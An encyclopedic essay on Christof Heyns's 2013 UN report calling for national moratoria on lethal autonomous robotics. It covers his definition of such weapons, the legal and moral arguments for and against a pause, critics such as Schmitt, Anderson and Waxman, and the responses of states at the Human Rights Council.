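# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN call for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robotics

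## What the 2013 report defined and what it asked for

Lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) are robotic weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who monitored unlawful killings for the United Nations, devoted his 2013 annual report to them. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked every state to suspend a list of activities with these weapons, from testing to use, until governments had agreed on an international framework. He also called for a panel of experts to propose this framework. The report (UN document A/HRC/23/47) is dated 9 April 2013 and went online on 26 April. Heyns presented it on 30 May to the Human Rights Council, the UN body of 47 elected states in Geneva. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal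 autonomous robotics’*, recorded the online release and the presentation for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that seeks a treaty ban.

Heyns taught law in Pretoria and had held his UN post since 2010, according to the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014). The Council appoints Special Rapporteurs as independent experts. The expert in Heyns's post writes to governments about alleged killings, visits countries that agree to it, issues press statements and reports to the Council each year. In the spring of 2013, Heyns was still waiting for Sri Lanka, Madagascar and Pakistan to agree to visits. His recommendations were not binding, and governments could ignore them. His predecessor, Philip Alston, noted in a United Nations report of August 2010 that the United States had given no substantive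 reply to his study of targeted killings, and that Israel and Russia had ignored it.

Heyns assessed the weapons under two bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It lets soldiers kill enemy fighters, but they must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals against states in both peace and war. It sets a much stricter standard outside armed conflict, where police may kill only as a last resort to protect life. Arbitrary killing is unlawful under both. Heyns expected LARs to have particular difficulty meeting the stricter standard, and thought states would be tempted to use them away from any battlefield, as they had with armed drones.

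Heyns's report had three immediate predecessors. In the first, Alston asked the UN Secretary-General to convene soldiers, officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to advise on robotic weapons, and suggested they consider whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Heyns wrote that he was repeating and strengthening that proposal. The other two appeared within two days of each other in November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, came first and called for a treaty against the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, followed and was the first public policy on the subject by any country. Heyns commended it as a form of moratorium, although senior officials could waive its limits.

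### The definition

Heyns defined LARs as robotic weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". To engage a target is to attack it. He took the wording from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept this definition when it reissued the Directive in January 2023, removing only the word "human" before "operator".

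A robot in this sense has sensors that monitor its surroundings, a processor that determines how to respond, and effectors that carry out the response. Heyns put words such as "choice" and "decides" in quotation marks and warned that autonomy here does not mean anything like free will or moral agency. People still program the machine's goals, switch it on and, if necessary, switch it off, which he called the "wider loop". But they no longer approve each target before the weapon fires.

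The narrower loop is the cycle of picking a target and attacking it. With a human in the loop, as with the armed drones of 2013, the weapon fires only when a person commands it. A human on the loop watches a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody commands the attack or can override it. Heyns placed these arrangements on a continuum, and he doubted that a human on the loop always has real control. An override works only if the supervisor can notice what the machine is about to do, judge whether it is right and step in before the shot. Robots often complete their processing in nanoseconds, so the shot may come before the supervisor has noticed anything. Even a supervisor who has time may have no practical access to the information the machine used to pick its target, and so no basis for objecting. Heyns concluded that in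 such circumstances the human is "de facto out of the loop" and the weapon is in effect a LAR.

Some evidence supported the worry. Alston's United Nations report had cited research in which operators' performance fell by half, on average, when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at a time. That research concerned remote control, so it bears only indirectly on the supervision of a weapon that fires by itself. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, also supported the principle. Human Rights Watch quoted his view that oversight by a mere "rubber stamp" would not be effective.

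Heyns also distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable environment. An autonomous system can work in an open environment, where conditions are unstructured and changing, so its behaviour may be unpredictable, especially in battle and when it interacts with other autonomous systems.

According to Heyns, both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch endorsed his definition, but their own definitions differ. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human on the loop, however attentive that human may be, because such a weapon can fire without further intervention. In Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), "fully autonomous weapons" are only those with no human supervision or with supervision too weak to matter. Heyns used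 the Pentagon's words, but in his remarks on the loop he drew a boundary close to Human Rights Watch's. The two definitions differ over weapons under effective human supervision, and some weapons that may fit that description had been in service for years.

### Existing weapons as test cases

Heyns listed six systems with various degrees of autonomy and stated that "robots with full lethal autonomy have not yet been deployed". Two of the six are fairly easy to place. The X-47B, a drone prototype that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, could take off from a carrier, land and navigate by itself, but none of that is targeting. The British Taranis prototype could search for, identify and locate enemies, yet could attack only when mission command authorised it, which puts a human in the loop. (Heyns added that Taranis could defend itself against enemy aircraft. If it could do so without authorisation,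 that function would meet the definition even though the rest of the aircraft did not.)

The Samsung sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas is harder to classify. It detected people with infrared sensors, and human operators controlled it, but it also had an "automatic mode". Alston's United Nations report cited media accounts that the South Korean sentry gun could fire by itself. The definition covers weapons that "can" select and engage targets, so on a literal reading a sentry with that capacity is a LAR even if the state that bought it never uses the automatic mode.

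Phalanx, a gun system on US warships, automatically detects, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and aircraft. The Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) does the same on land against incoming shells and rockets. Both select and engage targets once activated. Human Rights Watch nonetheless classed them as automatic because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, and added that they are defensive and aim at objects. The point about objects fits C-RAM better than Phalanx, since aircraft may have crews. Heyns's distinction between automatic and autonomous would allow the same classification, though he did not apply it to these two systems, and his definition did not exempt defensive weapons or weapons aimed at objects.

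Heyns described the Harpy, an Israeli weapon, as a "fire-and-forget" autonomous system that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. If the description is right, nobody approves the particular radar before the Harpy strikes it. People do decide to launch the weapon and fix its type of target, but on Heyns's account they do as much for every LAR, in the wider loop. The Harpy operates over hostile territory, which is hardly a structured environment, and this counts against calling it automatic even though it responds to a single kind of signal. Attacking radars can still count as *lethal* autonomy, because radars have crews and the definition doesn't specify the kind of target.

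Alston had classified the Harpy differently, grouping it with the Predator and Reaper drones as a semi-automated weapon with a "man in the loop" who chooses the target and fires. That is hard to reconcile with Heyns's account, in which the Harpy meets his definition. His statement that no such robot had been deployed holds only for some narrower idea of "full" autonomy that he did not spell out. He kept to that statement on the day of the presentation, when The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013), an agency report, reported his view that the technology was available but that no state was using weapons that could count as LARs.

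The United States made a similar objection about its own arsenal. According to the transcript Wareham published, its delegate, Stephen Townley, told the Council on 30 May that some existing systems "meet the basic definition of an autonomous weapon as used in this report". He named the ship-based Aegis and the land-based Patriot air defences, which for decades had been able to operate in a "human-supervised autonomous mode" against attacks that leave little time to react. Read literally, the report's definition does cover these systems, and a state that joined the moratorium on that reading would have to stop using them in that mode, a consequence Heyns never discussed.

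Pointing out that a human supervises these systems does not help much, because Aegis is run in its autonomous mode when people may be too slow to respond to the attack, and Heyns considers a supervisor who is too slow to be out of the loop. Whether the moratorium covers such systems therefore depends entirely on the distinction between automatic and autonomous. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who opposed the proposal, doubted that this distinction was clear enough. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a reply to the report, they argued that it would be hard to specify in a moratorium when a weapon is autonomous and when it is merely highly automated. They attributed the difficulty less to the formal definition than to how people and machines work together in practice. The test cases support their argument. Heyns had offered his definition only as "a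 starting point", which is adequate for a debate but hard for a government to use when deciding which weapons to suspend.

### The terms of the moratorium

In paragraph 113, Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to urge every state to declare and implement a national moratorium, and in paragraph 118 he asked the states directly, whether or not the Council acted. (Paragraph 118 cites paragraph 114 for the terms, evidently a slip for 113.) The moratoria would cover "at least" testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use, and would last until there was "an internationally agreed upon framework on the future of LARs".

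Each state would impose the moratorium on itself. Heyns proposed no common text, inspections or penalties, so a state could begin without waiting for others and could later withdraw without breaking a treaty. The moratorium would last until states agreed on a framework, but he set no date and did not say how many states had to agree. The framework did not have to be a treaty or prohibit anything, so an agreement that allowed LARs under certain conditions would also end the moratorium. If states never agreed on a framework, the suspension would continue indefinitely, and its practical effect would be close to that of a ban.

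Research is not on the list, and the omission looks deliberate. Ten paragraphs earlier, Heyns had listed the activities that disarmament treaties typically restrict, including research and development. That earlier list also included retention and stockpiling, which he left out of his own, so a state that already had such weapons could have kept them. His discussion of the technology suggests why he left out research. He called the free pursuit of scientific study "a powerful disincentive" to regulating research, and he pointed out that the same robotic platform may defuse a bomb or carry a weapon. A ban on research into LARs would have to identify the lethal part of general work on sensors, navigation and software, which may not have one at that stage.

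The exemption has limits. Engineers test as they develop, so a halt to testing would probably stop most weapons programmes well before they produced a finished weapon. Heyns also worried about "technology creep", in which something dangerous arrives gradually and almost unnoticed. The words "at least" left any state free to suspend research as well.

Others soon described the request differently. The UN's own press release of 30 May, reproduced in Wittes (2013), *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, announced a call for "a global pause in the development and deployment" of LARs, which is wider than the report's request. The release's later list of activities is narrower than the report's because it omits testing and the words "at least". The headline of UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* widened the request again,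 and *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the campaign group Article 36, summarised it as a moratorium on development. *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), by the legal news service JURIST, went furthest by calling the request a ban in its headline, although its first sentence called it a moratorium.

Heyns asked for a moratorium rather than a ban, which would have no built-in end. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty banning the weapons, including their development. Heyns set out the case for a blanket prohibition alongside the case that such weapons might save lives, and wanted states to consider both during the pause.

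A moratorium also differs from the legal review that many states were already required to conduct. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, in good faith, and need not disclose the result. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, has long had its own formal review process. An Article 36 review concerns one weapon at a time and may well end in approval, whereas the moratorium would apply to the whole class of weapons whatever the reviews found. However, the duty to review begins with the "study" of a weapon, a stage the moratorium would not cover.

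### The other recommendations

Heyns wanted states to tell other countries, at a minimum, what procedure they follow in these reviews, even if they keep the outcome secret. He also asked them to be as open as possible about how they test robotic systems. They should declare that they would abide by IHL and IHRL in all activities with robotic weapons, put processes in place to ensure compliance at every stage of development, and share good practice with other states. He asked UN agencies to press for the same transparency, regional organisations to support the moratoria, and developers of robotic systems to write codes of conduct or strengthen existing ones. He asked non-governmental organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross to raise awareness and help states bring their procedures into line with the law.

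Heyns's most concrete proposal, after the moratorium itself, was a High Level Panel. He asked the Council to invite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene it "as a matter of priority", with experts in law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. The panel would have a year to publish a report. It would take stock of the technology, evaluate the legal, ethical and policy issues, assess whether existing international and domestic law was adequate, propose a framework for the international community and suggest how to follow up its work.

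The moratorium was to end when a framework was adopted, and the panel's would have been the natural candidate. But the experts could only propose a framework, and the one-year deadline applied to their report, not to any agreement among states. Heyns also mentioned in his conclusions an international body that would monitor the situation and set out longer-term options. That body or a successor would continue to work as the technology changed. He did not make clear how it related to the panel, and on 30 May Argentina, speaking for the Latin American and Caribbean states, asked him whether the two were the same.

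## Heyns's arguments for a pause and the objections to them

Heyns gave five reasons for holding LARs back. States might be unable to control the technology once armies had it. The weapons might be incapable of complying with IHL. Perhaps nobody could fairly be held responsible for their mistakes. They might make wars easier to start. It might also be wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill. The first four reasons depend on facts that nobody knew in 2013, and a pause would give people time to learn some of them. But if killing by machine is wrong in itself, a pause is not enough, and the weapons should never be used.

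Heyns's main critics were American lawyers. Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, responded to Human Rights Watch two months before Heyns's report. He was arguing against a ban, and not all of his arguments apply to a moratorium. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also opposed a treaty ban. Replying to Heyns in Lawfare, they acknowledged that he presented opposing views better than most advocates of a ban did.

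### Acting before the weapons exist

Governments able to build LARs said they had no plans to use them, but Heyns expected this to change. He noted that armed forces first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and ruled out attacks because of the harm they foresaw, but changed their minds once the machines offered an advantage.

He also drew on a dilemma from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can still change the course of a technology while it is new, but they know little then about the harm it will do. By the time they know, it is in wide use and vested interests defend it. Heyns thought an arms race would make late control even harder. He also thought that if planners assume LARs are coming, they will fund them and make the assumption come true. He concluded that states should halt LARs while it was still easy to do so.

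The dilemma does not settle what to do, because people who write rules early know as little as everyone else. A moratorium partly avoids this problem, since states can suspend work without knowing the right permanent rule. Schmitt used the same ignorance to argue against a ban. He wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and that a ban based on speculation would forfeit uses that might spare civilians. He found almost no precedent for banning a weapon before anyone had fielded it. The one recent exception was the permanently blinding laser, which armed forces could easily give up because a temporarily blinding laser serves much the same purpose. But Schmitt conceded that nobody could yet say whether autonomous weapons would prove less harmful, which is close to Heyns's own premise. His objection is weaker against a moratorium than against a ban, because states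 can lift a moratorium.

Anderson and Waxman agreed with Heyns about the timing. They called a wait-and-see policy shortsighted and wanted legal and ethical standards in place before designs became hard to change. But they saw no clear line between automation and autonomy, so instead of a moratorium they preferred that the United States and its partners develop standards through their own weapons reviews and then promote them abroad. They predicted in Lawfare that a moratorium would attract the states with the least invested in the technology and that the most worrying actors would defect.

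### Distinction and proportionality

The two most relevant rules of international humanitarian law are distinction between fighters and civilians, and proportionality. Proportionality weighs the civilian harm an attacker expects against the expected military advantage. In Schmitt's example, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen has not broken the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive relative to that advantage.

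Heyns argued that LARs would often fail at distinction. A robot may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and in an insurgency it would have to identify fighters by interpreting their behaviour. He cited the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a campaigner for a ban, who considered existing sensors inadequate. Proportionality seemed harder still, because the value of a target changes as a war goes on and lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith", which are difficult to program.

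Heyns did not conclude that every LAR would break the law. In one of his two test cases, a system on a traditional battlefield only returns fire. Few civilians are present, and anyone who shoots at the machine is clearly taking part in the fighting, so the task requires little judgement, though the machine could still hit a soldier who fires and then surrenders. In the other case, a robot must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Because their clothing does not distinguish them, the robot has to work out what the object is and what the person means to do with it. A machine that handles the first case correctly might fail in the second. Heyns therefore asked whether states could permit LARs in some situations and prohibit them in others, which would amount to regulation.

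Schmitt reached a similar position by distinguishing unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert. For proportionality, he suggested that people set a deliberately low limit on civilian harm for each type of target, such as a tank, and let the weapon adjust that limit by rule, for instance raising it if it found many tanks together. He admitted that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future.

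In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) replied to examples like the desert. He argued that whoever chooses an area without civilians has already distinguished civilians from targets, so the example is evidence of human control and little evidence of the machine's judgement. He is right about this, but Schmitt's legal point holds, because the weapon still selects its own targets and its use is lawful.

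Ronald Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots might eventually obey IHL better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin, who worked at Georgia Tech with some US Army funding, had designed an "ethical governor", software that checks proposed attacks against coded legal rules and blocks those that break them. He had tested the prototype only in simulation and described the work as "baby-steps". He and Schmitt both pointed to the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The case is good evidence that people under stress misread accurate instruments, but it does not show whether a machine in sole charge would have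 held its fire.

Heyns acknowledged that if Arkin's hopes came true, states might have a duty to use such robots, and he compared this to the argument that armies with precise bombs should use them. Schmitt based the duty on the legal requirement to take precautions, under which an attacker must choose, among the weapons available for the same military result, the one likely to harm civilians least. The same requirement would forbid using an autonomous weapon where a human-operated one could achieve the same result with less harm and no significant risk to its operator.

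Doubts about compliance therefore support a pause, or limits on particular uses. They would support a permanent ban only if no machine could ever comply, and in 2017 Heyns expected the number of lawful cases to grow as technology improved. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how states develop and deploy them. The complaint about definitions could be made against Heyns, but he never claimed that all such weapons would fail to comply.

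### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Heyns started from the premise that somebody must be answerable when a weapon kills unlawfully. A robot cannot be held responsible, because it has no moral agency. If no human can fairly be held responsible either, there is an accountability gap, and armies could use LARs with impunity. Heyns thought that a weapon with this effect should count as unlawful, and cited the philosopher Robert Sparrow, among others, in support.

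The programmer is an obvious person to hold responsible. Schmitt pointed out that anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them. But Heyns worried about unintended errors in a machine so complex that no single person understands how its parts interact.

Manufacturers could pay compensation under rules like strict product liability, which do not require proof of fault. But courts had hardly applied such rules to robots, and victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

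Commanders are already responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand a LAR's programming well enough for it to be fair to hold them responsible for its actions in the same way. Schmitt replied with an easier case, in which an operator sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where they mix with fighters. He said the operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does a commander who orders it.

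A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Anderson and Waxman thought the law of war had always worked mainly by holding states responsible. They considered it wrong to give up real reductions in harm so that a person could always be blamed. Heyns partly agreed and suggested more emphasis on state responsibility.

In Schmitt's examples, somebody knew or should have known what the weapon would do. They do not cover a weapon that passes its legal review, is deployed in a suitable place and then kills civilians through a fault nobody could have foreseen. Ordinary missiles also malfunction, sometimes without anybody having committed a crime, so this gap in accountability is not entirely new. LARs would widen it because the machine would also make the choices that soldiers now answer for.

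Heyns listed several possible ways to fix the accountability problem. States could assign responsibility before they use a LAR, which guarantees that someone is named, although that person may have had no power to prevent the death. They could require recordings and review the footage after every lethal use. The footage would often be better evidence than a soldier's memory, but it would show what the machine did without settling who was at fault. States could also split liability among several people, but by 2017 Heyns saw the danger that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. The accountability argument justifies a pause while lawyers work on such schemes, and a ban if none of them succeeds.

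### Making war easier to start

People are reluctant to go to war partly because they do not want to die, lose those they love or kill others. Heyns thought that people would feel less of this reluctance if their state sent LARs in place of soldiers. The public might lose interest and leave officials to decide whether to use force on financial and diplomatic grounds. If voters would never have accepted a ground war, the real alternative to unmanned weapons may be no force at all, though governments may present the weapons as a cheaper alternative to ground troops.

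Heyns considered the objection that this reasoning would condemn any technology that makes war less deadly. He replied that when one side runs no risk, the result may be one-sided killing rather than war. That distinction may matter morally, but it does not show that more people would die. He also observed that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without LARs there are four conflicts in a decade and each kills 1,000 people, for a total of 4,000. If LARs reduce the deaths per conflict to 600 but there are eight conflicts, the total is 4,800. If there are only six, the total is 3,600, which is lower than without LARs. In this example, total deaths rise only if the number of conflicts grows by a factor of more than 1,000/600, or about 1.67. Heyns estimated neither the fall in deaths per conflict nor the growth in the number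 of conflicts, so he showed only that total deaths could rise.

Anderson and Waxman called the argument misconceived. They wrote that denying soldiers and civilians protection so that politicians will hesitate to fight treats these people as hostages. This objection overlooks the people who would die in the additional wars. They argued more convincingly that the number of wars depends far more on politics, diplomacy and threats than on the weapons available, and that some uses of force, such as stopping atrocities, are desirable. Heyns's argument also applies to remotely piloted drones, which the moratorium did not cover. Heyns answered that LARs take the problem to its extreme, but a difference of degree is a modest basis for suspending LARs and not drones.

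### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Suppose that LARs obeyed IHL and saved lives overall. Heyns still asked whether it would be wrong to let them decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters who are lawful targets. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if the answer is yes, no level of accuracy can justify the weapon. The argument has two premises:

1. Killing a person, even in war, requires a human being who deliberates and takes responsibility for the death.
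2. When a LAR kills, no human being has deliberated in the required way.

It follows that killing with a LAR is always wrong. This would justify a permanent ban, and a moratorium only as a first step.

For the first premise, Heyns relied on Peter Asaro, a philosopher who supports a ban. Asaro argues that IHL implicitly requires a human to decide to use lethal force and forbids delegating that decision to an automated process. Heyns also cited the Hague Convention's rule that combatants must have a person in command, and the Martens Clause, which invokes humanity and the public conscience. Neither gives much support. The Hague rule does not require the commander to choose each target, and Schmitt pointed out that the Martens Clause applies only where treaties leave a gap, and that few gaps remain for weapons.

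The moral case is stronger. Soldiers sometimes spare people whom they may lawfully kill, whereas a robot built to meet the legal minimum would never do more than the law requires. In 2017 Heyns described two barriers to the use of force. It must be lawful, and a person must also find it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second barrier. He compared them to mandatory death sentences, which are objectionable because a legislature condemns people in advance, without considering their circumstances. Schmitt replied to appeals to compassion that emotion also drives people to commit atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans.

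Anderson and Waxman rejected the premise. They argued that whether an attacker reliably meets the standards of the law matters more morally than whether it is a human or a machine. They expected driverless cars and robotic surgery to change people's intuitions. Heyns later replied that engineers design cars to avoid harm but weapons to inflict it. This difference explains why weapons need a stronger justification, but it does not explain why a weapon that spares more civilians could never be justified.

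The second premise is easier to dispute, because on Heyns's own account people still set a LAR's goals and activate it. A commander who sends one against a column of tanks has thought about killing the crews. Anyone who considers this insufficient has to require deliberation about each victim, close to the moment of death, and that standard would also condemn much long-range bombardment. Heyns avoided this result in 2017 by requiring human deliberation somewhere in the process, though not for every release of force, but some LARs would also meet that requirement.

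Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argued that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the fact that they are not human, and he challenged both the moral and the practical critiques. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), disputed his view of the weapons' benefits and dangers but welcomed his reminder not to treat a weapon as if it were a person. Heller's rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), responded to their charge that he was too optimistic about technology. Their point of agreement matters for Heyns's argument because, if a weapon is not a person, "the machine decides" is shorthand for choices that people made earlier. The dispute is then about how early and how general those choices may be.

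### The burden of proof

In paragraph 109, Heyns placed the burden of proof on those who want to deploy LARs. They must provide "considerable proof" that specific uses should be permitted in particular circumstances. If the evidence is inconclusive, the weapon stays out of use. A state could not win approval for LARs in general, so proof that a return-fire system is safe on an open battlefield would not justify using it in a city.

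Schmitt, by contrast, thought it arguably irresponsible to prohibit autonomous weapons when nobody could rule out that they would protect civilians. Anderson and Waxman added that those who prohibit a technology must take responsibility for any benefits lost. Both sides accepted that the evidence was incomplete, but they disagreed about whether it would be worse to field a weapon that kills unlawfully or to forgo one that would have saved lives. Heyns justified his choice in paragraph 111 by arguing that, without moratoria, states might take steps that are difficult to reverse. States can lift a moratorium more easily than they can recall weapons that have spread. Deaths that a better weapon would have prevented are also irreversible, but no such weapon existed in 2013.

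The terms of the moratorium made this burden hard to meet. A developer can hardly prove that a LAR recognises civilians without testing it, and testing was among the activities Heyns wanted to suspend. *War robots will lessen killing*, an October 2013 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, suggested that more testing would answer the concerns better than a moratorium. The expert panel could have proposed a framework that allowed supervised tests, but Heyns did not explain how developers could gather proof in the meantime.

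Even so, Arkin, the best-known advocate of ethical military robots, wrote in 2013 that he supported the call for a moratorium, citing Heyns's report as his example. In the same paper, he called demands for an outright ban premature and said a ban was apparently unenforceable, though he did not oppose removing the weapons in principle if international society chose to do so. He wanted a narrower moratorium than Heyns did, under which the technology would have to meet international standards before anyone considered deploying it, and he warned against stifling research.

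Mary Ellen O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Killing* reports that Wendell Wallach, who chaired a technology and ethics study group at Yale, called for a moratorium in the same year. O'Connell herself favoured a treaty ban. By 2017 Heyns had also moved towards a ban. He wanted to prohibit weapons without "meaningful human control", even if they proved better than people at choosing targets. He meant enough control for a person to be the real decision-maker and to answer for the result. He still opposed a ban on all autonomy in targeting as too blunt.

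## How states answered and whether any declared a moratorium

No government appears to have declared the national moratorium that Heyns described in paragraph 113 of his report. When he presented the report on 30 May 2013, Sierra Leone and Cuba endorsed the idea, but neither announced a suspension of its own. The closest measure is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Heyns had praised as a moratorium of sorts.

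### The debate of 30 May 2013

The transcripts Wareham published contain statements by 19 states and three groups: the European Union, the Latin American and Caribbean states, and the Organization of the Islamic Conference. No state opposed further discussion, and nearly everyone thanked Heyns for his report, though thanking him did not commit them to his recommendations.

Yvette Stevens, speaking for Sierra Leone, gave the clearest endorsement. She repeated the terms of paragraph 113 almost word for word and also backed the High Level Panel. Cuba supported a moratorium on the same activities until an international conference could set rules. Its delegate added this while speaking; the written version of the speech did not mention a moratorium. UN Geneva's official meeting summary omits both endorsements. It reports that "several delegations" recommended a ban, but in the transcripts only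 Pakistan did.

Anger about armed drones partly motivated both endorsements. Cuba's delegate spoke of "drones, and other lethal autonomous robots", and Stevens said that such robots had already struck suspected terrorists outside conflict zones. Iran accused the United States of using LARs in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Human operators controlled the drones they meant, so the moratorium would not have covered them. Britain and the United States both pointed out the difference between these drones and LARs.

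Pakistan wanted to "move beyond national moratoria" and asked states to consider a ban on use. Its delegate, Mariam Aftab, argued that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a weapon once armed forces operate it. She cited the treaty protocol against blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early. Speaking more cautiously for the 56 members of the Islamic group, Aftab asked Heyns whether national moratoria would be enough or whether states should begin work towards a ban. Algeria asked him what measures he would advise in addition to the moratorium. Iran's response was too hedged to count as an endorsement. It said it shared his recommendations but that they needed "careful and thorough consideration".

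Britain was the only state to declare its opposition to a ban. Its delegate considered existing law sufficient and did not mention a moratorium. But the moratorium Heyns proposed was to last until states agreed on a new framework, and Britain had little reason to join because it saw no need for a new framework.

France said that it did not have or intend to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently, and that people must keep their role in the decision to open fire. It did not ask other states to do the same.

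Germany said three of Heyns's four recommendations to states were worth considering: that they commit themselves to international law, be open about how they evaluate new weapons, and join an international debate. It left out the fourth, a moratorium. China thought the discussion was at a very early stage and wanted more study before anyone decided on action. Russia was more worried, and said that lethal autonomous robots could undermine the international legal order. Its delegate asked what delegating decisions to a machine would mean for the law, but took no position on a moratorium.

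The United States agreed that the weapons might raise important legal, policy and ethical issues. It called on all states to be lawful, prudent and responsible "when considering whether to incorporate" autonomy into weapons. That wording implies that states will keep making such decisions, whereas Heyns wanted them to wait.

Most of the other states raised concerns without choosing a remedy. Mexico wanted legal accountability for how states acquire, develop and transfer weapons, as well as how they use them. Switzerland insisted that states may never delegate their responsibility for lethal force. Morocco wanted to balance legitimate military needs with the right to life, and suggested a code of conduct.

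The response fits Anderson and Waxman's prediction that a moratorium would attract the states with the least invested in the technology. None of the Security Council's five permanent members endorsed the moratorium. Israel and South Korea, whose weapons Heyns had listed, did not speak. But these were short first reactions to a report that had been public for about a month, and a government that said nothing about the moratorium in May 2013 could still have adopted one later.

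### Promises not to deploy

Heyns told the Council that some states developing such weapons had committed not to deploy them for the foreseeable future, according to The New York Times. Army Technology, a trade publication, claimed that the British and French parliaments had debated the report and gone "beyond a moratorium" by saying they would not deploy such systems.

Unlike a moratorium, a promise never to deploy a weapon has no built-in end. But it covers less, because a state that makes only that promise may still test the weapon, build it and sell it abroad. France's statement in Geneva covered possession and acquisition, and by implication use, but not what French companies might test or export. It was also a statement of intention, which a later government could drop without announcing the change.

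Parliamentary debates are weaker evidence still. ICLA, an international law institute at the University of Pretoria, recorded that the House of Commons discussed the issue within a month of Heyns's presentation and that the European Parliament adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons. These responses show that the report reached legislators quickly, but a Commons discussion does not suspend a weapons programme, and the European Parliament has no authority over national arsenals.

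### Directive 3000.09 as "a form of moratorium"

In paragraph 108 of his report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns credited the United States with "imposing a form of moratorium" and hoped its example would help win support for moratoria elsewhere. He said the US directive banned the development and fielding of lethal autonomous robotics unless officials followed certain procedures. Almost any licensing system fits that description, so whether the directive was a moratorium depends on what the procedures were.

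Human Rights Watch described the limits in its review of the 2012 US policy. Weapons that selected and attacked targets without human supervision could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, and only against objects. Weapons under human supervision could defend a local area against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, but could not select people as targets. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any autonomous weapon outside these limits, both before formal development and before fielding. Its developers had to test it under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat it. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive many of these requirements, but not a legal review.

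Human Rights Watch called the Directive "in effect a moratorium" with the possibility of waivers. In an April 2013 press release, Human Rights Watch (2013) went further, calling it the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. Two days before the Council debate, Human Rights Watch (2013) wrote that the Directive required, for now, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. That overstated the text, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as the organisation had itself complained, did not make clear what level was appropriate.

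American officials did not use the word moratorium. In Geneva, Stephen Townley thanked Heyns for recognising the Directive but described it as a "prudent, flexible, and responsible framework" for developing and using autonomy in weapons. According to a later analysis in Lawfare, the Directive bans nothing and only determines which weapons need an extra review before anyone can develop them, though many people inside and outside the Pentagon had misunderstood it.

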